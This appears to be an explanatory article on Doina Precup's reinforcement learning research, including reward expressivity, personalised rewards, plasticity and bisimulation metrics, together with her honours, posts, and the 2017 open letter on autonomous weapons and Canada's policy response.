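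They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them by a single action, then solves a set of linear inequalities for rewards that put the acceptable ones ahead. The 2025 McGill slides cite the paper for the claim that finding the right reward can be "surprisingly easy". That is true of the computation, but Alice has to know the environment and be able to list the acceptable policies, and real designers often can't do either. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

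The theorem does not contradict *Reward is Enough*. One task that no Markov reward can express is enough to refute the Markov form of the reward hypothesis. *Reward is Enough* requires only that some rewards lead to intelligence in rich environments, which could be true even if many tasks have no suitable reward. *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of McGill University slides from Precup's course page, lists the two hypotheses separately. The theorem does weaken one supporting step in *Reward is Enough*, the idea that rewards are a flexible way to represent goals. Abel and colleagues left to future work the question of whether rewards can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

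The paper won one of six outstanding paper awards at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference that received 9,122 submissions that year, according to McGill University's *Precup and Bellemare win NeurIPS outstanding paper awards!* (2021). Another went to a paper on statistical uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning by Rishabh Agarwal and others, including McGill's Marc Bellemare.

### Rewards for individual people

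Companies that train language models usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, then fit one reward model to everyone's choices. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) objected that this ignores disagreement among people. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time. A model that picks answers in proportion to their popularity disappoints everyone about half the time.

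Precup and her co-authors therefore gave each person $h$ a separate reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r_h(x,y) = w_{h,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \cdots + w_{h,d}\,\phi_d(x,y)$$

The features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ are the same for everyone, and the weights $w_h$ measure how much person $h$ likes or dislikes each feature. During training, a neural network learns the features and each rater's weights together from the raters' comparisons, so nobody has to explain their taste. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights have to be learned, which is ordinary logistic regression and needs few examples.

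Their mathematical analysis can also guide data collection. With a fixed number of raters, their bound on the error never falls to zero, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a new rater.

In their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues invented users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible users. They trained a small Gemma model on about 61,000 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 new users. After ten comparisons from a user, it predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. With the same ten examples in their prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two large language models from 2024, did no better than chance. Fitting personal weights to features from an ordinary reward model did not help either,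 so the features have to be learned in training that distinguishes between raters.

Testing on these artificial users favours the method because their preferences are weighted sums, exactly as the model assumes. In a harder test, existing reward models trained on human preferences stood in for users. The new method matched or clearly beat the simpler ones in most cases, but real people have not yet tried it.

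The approach has something in common with what Vamplew and his co-authors had asked for, since the model keeps several components of reward separate and needs only a new set of weights to adapt to a new person. But it still adds the components into one number at the end, so it can miss balanced compromises, like the delivery robot.

### Agents that never stop learning

Continual reinforcement learning is about agents that never stop learning. One obstacle is that neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of plasticity that applies to any agent. Precup and her former student Khetarpal are among its 16 authors.

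They define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its later actions. For an agent that acts $n$ times in a given environment, a simple version is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the observations so far, $O_{1:i-1}$, help predict the next action $A_i$ once the earlier actions are known. An agent that ignores its observations scores zero. The full definition also covers any stretch of time within the agent's life. Empowerment, an older concept, measures the same kind of influence in the other direction, from the agent's actions to its later observations.

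The "mirror" in the title refers to the result that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's power to influence Bob equals Bob's capacity to respond to her. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, which treat agent and environment as the same kind of object.

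The more substantial result is a trade-off between plasticity and empowerment. Over the same period, the two together cannot exceed a limit set by the period's length and the number of possible actions and observations. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse learns something new every time it looks. In the rightmost room, the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing by looking at it. The rooms in between mix the two. An agent can still alternate between periods of high plasticity and high empowerment.

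The definition has some odd consequences. A thermostat has plasticity because it reacts to the temperature, although it never learns. In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity, even one learning to solve a maze, because its own actions determine everything it sees. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead. They leave practical ways of estimating plasticity to future work.

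Precup used both concepts in *Continual reinforcement learning*, a July 2026 MathPsych/ICCM conference talk on how to formalise the problem and what methods might solve it. Her abstract also mentions complementary learning systems, a theory from psychology that the brain combines fast learning of particular events with slow learning of general patterns.

### The 2026 change of leadership

In August 2026, Demis Hassabis handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to employees from Pichai and Hassabis. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* linked the change to Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that several top researchers had left for competitors. Neither source reports a change in Precup's post, and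 Mila's undated profile still lists her as head of the Montreal office.

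## Which honours and public roles has she held, and which are current?

### Honours

Besides the prizes for single papers, Precup has received several honours for her work as a whole. The most prestigious is probably her election in 2022 as a Fellow of the Royal Society of Canada, the country's national academy. Her election was announced on 8 September, according to McGill University's *Prof. Doina Precup elected Fellow of the Royal Society of Canada* (2022).

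The society cited her for options, the option-critic architecture, off-policy learning and "pioneering work on bisimulation metrics", according to the Royal Society of Canada's *Class of 2022* (2022). A bisimulation metric measures how differently two states of an MDP behave. Two states are close if each action earns about the same reward in both and leads to states that are also close. If every action has a certain outcome, the distance between states $s$ and $t$ is

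$$d(s,t) = \max_a \bigl(|r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma\, d(s_a,t_a)\bigr)$$

where $s_a$ and $t_a$ are the states that action $a$ leads to. Suppose two rooms offer the same rewards, but every action leads from them to two further rooms whose rewards differ by 1, and after that everything is the same. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the further rooms are a distance of 1 apart and the first two a distance of 0.9. The best total reward an agent can expect from one state never differs from that of another by more than the distance between them. A planner can therefore treat close states as one, which makes a large problem smaller, and calculate a limit on the resulting error.

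The society also credited her with uses of machine learning in medicine that "have made a difference in practice", but it did not name any. The brain tumour benchmark BRATS is a plausible example, while her fertility model is less likely because it still needed testing.

In 2017, CIFAR also made her a fellow of Learning in Machines & Brains, a research programme that Yoshua Bengio co-directed at the time. The same year, the Creative Destruction Lab, a Canadian programme for technology startups, gave her its Ideas Award. She describes the award on her home page as a prize for new ideas in science and technology that make Canada more competitive.

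The third was a Google Focused Research Award, listed in CIFAR's profile of Precup. Google used these awards to fund academic research on subjects that interested the company, so this one was closer to a grant than to a prize. She received it in the year she joined DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google.

### Fellow, senior member or associate fellow?

Published profiles of Precup differ on two of her memberships. The Reasoning and Learning Lab's profile lists her as a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. This appears to be a mistake, because her name is not on AAAI's list of all fellows elected from 1990 to 2026.

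She is a senior member of AAAI, which is a separate status. Her home page gives the year as 2016, while CIFAR's profile gives 2015. Mila's French profile calls her a member of AAAI, which is correct but less specific.

AAAI elects fellows for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. It has elected all three of Precup's co-authors on *Reward is Enough*: Sutton in 2001, Singh in 2011 and Silver in 2022. Joelle Pineau, her co-director at the lab, is also a fellow, as is Ronald Parr, who had independently proved a result very similar to the main theorem about options. Precup's record looks comparable to some of theirs. AAAI members have to nominate candidates before a committee of nine fellows considers them, so her absence may only mean that nobody has nominated her.

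The sources also disagree about CIFAR. Precup's home page and her profile from the Gairdner Foundation, which awards prizes for medical research, list her as a senior fellow since 2017. CIFAR itself lists her as an associate fellow. Since CIFAR makes the appointments, its listing is the better guide to her present status. She may well have been a senior fellow earlier, as her home page may be out of date (its latest event is from 2022), but CIFAR's profile gives no date for a change.

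### Current posts

Most profiles of Precup are undated, so the table gives the earliest date that fits their contents. For example, the Gairdner profile uses the name Google DeepMind, which the company adopted in 2023.

| Post | Source | Date of source |
|---|---|---|
| Associate professor, School of Computer Science, McGill | McGill's page on Precup | Undated |
| Core Academic Member, Mila | Mila's profile of Precup | Undated, but includes work from 2026 |
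| Head of the Montreal office, Google DeepMind | Mila's profile of Precup | Undated, but includes work from 2026 |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chair | CIFAR's profile of Precup | 2023 or later |
| Associate fellow, Learning in Machines & Brains | CIFAR's profile of Precup | 2023 or later |
| Co-director, Reasoning and Learning Lab | Gairdner's profile of Precup | 2023 or later |

Sources differ more on Precup's title at DeepMind than on her job there. Her home page lists her as both a research director at DeepMind and the research team lead of DeepMind Montreal. These are compatible, since the first is probably her rank in the company and the second her role in the Montreal office. Mila and CIFAR list only the team lead role. Her other personal page describes her as a "principal scientist" who leads the Montreal team. This may be an earlier rank, since the Gairdner profile, from 2023 or later, lists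 her as research director.

Precup no longer seems to be an associate dean or hold a Canada Research Chair, though some online biographies still list both posts. Her term as associate dean ended in 2017. She still had the Canada Research Chair in November of that year, but her home page and the Mila and CIFAR profiles mention only the Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

Precup's home page also lists several smaller roles as current. She is associate scientific director of Healthy Brains for Healthy Lives, the McGill neuroscience programme, and sits on Mila's scientific committee. She leads research on learning at UNIQUE, a centre for AI and neuroscience supported by a Quebec government research fund. The page seems to date from about 2022, so some of these roles may have ended since.

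### National service

From 2010 to 2016, Precup served on the committee that evaluates computer science applications for Discovery Grants, first as a member and then as chair. These grants support professors' long-term research programmes. They come from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), Canada's main federal funder in those fields.

She was then elected the first president of CSCan-InfoCan, a national association for computer science. She served from 2017 to 2021 and afterwards stayed on its executive committee as past president.

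She also chaired the national programme committee of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. Her home page lists the role in the past tense without dates, so she had probably finished by about 2022. The strategy funds the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, including hers, which might look like a conflict of interest despite the international review of nominations.

### Two training programmes

In 2017 Precup co-founded the AI4Good Lab to bring more women into machine learning. CIFAR describes it as a seven-week training programme for undergraduate and graduate students who identify as women. Participants develop applications meant to benefit society.

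A year later she founded the Eastern European Machine Learning Summer School with Viorica Patraucean and Razvan Pascanu. Its aims are to make machine learning education more accessible in Eastern Europe and to encourage research there. The school can introduce students to current research and researchers without their having to emigrate, though it cannot replace a doctorate abroad like Precup's.

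On her second personal page, Precup describes both programmes as her part in making sure AI develops "in an equitable and inclusive way". The profiles of her contain no attendance figures for either programme and no information about what participants did afterwards, so it is hard to tell how much the programmes have changed who works in the field.

### The letter on autonomous weapons

On 2 November 2017, about four weeks after DeepMind announced its Montreal office, Precup and four others published an open letter to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau about lethal autonomous weapons. Her co-authors were Bengio, Sutton, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Ian Kerr, a University of Ottawa law professor who led the effort. More than 200 Canadian researchers supported the letter at first, according to the University of Ottawa's *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada*. The number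 later passed 650.

In *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*, Kerr, Bengio and colleagues (2017) asked Canada to announce its support for a ban at a United Nations meeting in Geneva later that month, which would have made it the 20th country to do so. They also asked it to work with other states on a new international agreement. The meeting was part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as those that harm civilians indiscriminately.

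The letter opposed weapons that "remove meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the use of lethal force, not all military uses of AI. Under this definition, a system that helps a soldier read a map would be acceptable, but one that picks out people and fires on them by itself would not.

Kerr and colleagues gave two main reasons. The practical one was that such weapons would allow wars on a larger scale than ever before, and too fast for people to follow. The moral one was that machines should not decide who lives and who dies. They also appealed to Canada's history, since the country had started the process that led to the international ban on landmines in the 1990s.

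The practical and moral reasons lead to different conclusions if the weapons turn out to be accurate. A supporter of the weapons could argue that a machine might make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier and so kill fewer civilians. This would weaken part of the practical case for a ban but not the moral one. Kerr anticipated the argument when he told the press that efficacy alone could never justify handing such decisions to machines. But if accurate weapons did save many lives, a ban would mean more deaths, and the letter did not discuss this.

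Three of the five authors, Hinton, Sutton and Precup, also worked for Google or DeepMind at the time, but only Hinton signed with his company title. Precup signed as a McGill professor, so she did not commit DeepMind to anything by signing.

She and Bengio were the two authors whom journalists could contact with technical questions. She said that AI could be a force for good and that researchers had a moral obligation to keep it from being "mis-appropriated for harm". A month earlier, according to McGill Reporter's *Doina Precup to head DeepMind's new AI lab*, she had called DeepMind's mission of "solving intelligence" perfectly aligned with her own goals. The two positions are consistent, because she wanted to restrict a particular use of AI and not research on it. Her comment was about misuse by people and did not address the possibility that AI systems might escape human control, which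 Bengio and Hinton have since warned about.

### What the government did

Seven months later, Trudeau had apparently still not replied. In June 2018 the opposition MP Kennedy Stewart asked in a written parliamentary question when he would reply. Stewart also asked whether the government was working on a national policy on these weapons, since its defence policy had only one sentence on them, and how it would keep Canadian AI out of them. The government tabled its answer as a separate document, according to openparliament.ca's *Question No. 1645*.

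Canada's position changed on 13 December 2019, when the new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, received instructions to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. Until then Canada had been more of an observer than a participant in the UN talks, according to *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons* by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation that welcomed the change.

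This came close to what the letter had first asked for, but two years later. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because 19 other countries had already backed a ban and campaigners were pressing for one internationally. The instructions may also cover less than the letter did. If a machine selects a target and a person has two seconds to approve it, the weapon is not fully autonomous, but few people would call the human control meaningful.

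In February 2020, officials sent Champagne a memorandum on how to carry out the instructions, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020). Little seems to have followed that year. Canada did not speak during a week of UN sessions in September, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*, and Champagne never focused on the issue when he explained his priorities. The pandemic explains some of this, but Germany took a leading role in the same year.

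Canada later contributed more to the talks, including papers on algorithmic bias and on how existing humanitarian law could shape regulation. But according to Martin's *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, in 2026 it still had not given concrete support to negotiations on a binding treaty. Nor had it placed meaningful limits on its own military's use of AI, so the letter's second request was still unmet more than eight years later.

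By then the talks had produced a draft known as the "rolling text". In September 2025 a group of 42 states led by Brazil called for negotiations based on it, and by March 2026 more than 70 states, over half of the parties to the CCW, supported this. Martin urged Canada to join them, arguing that the draft closely matched Canada's stated views on human control. The issue had also become more urgent since 2019, when Project Ploughshares wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. Martin argued that weapons with very little human supervision had probably already been used in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran. The mandate for the talks was due to expire at a conference in November 2026.
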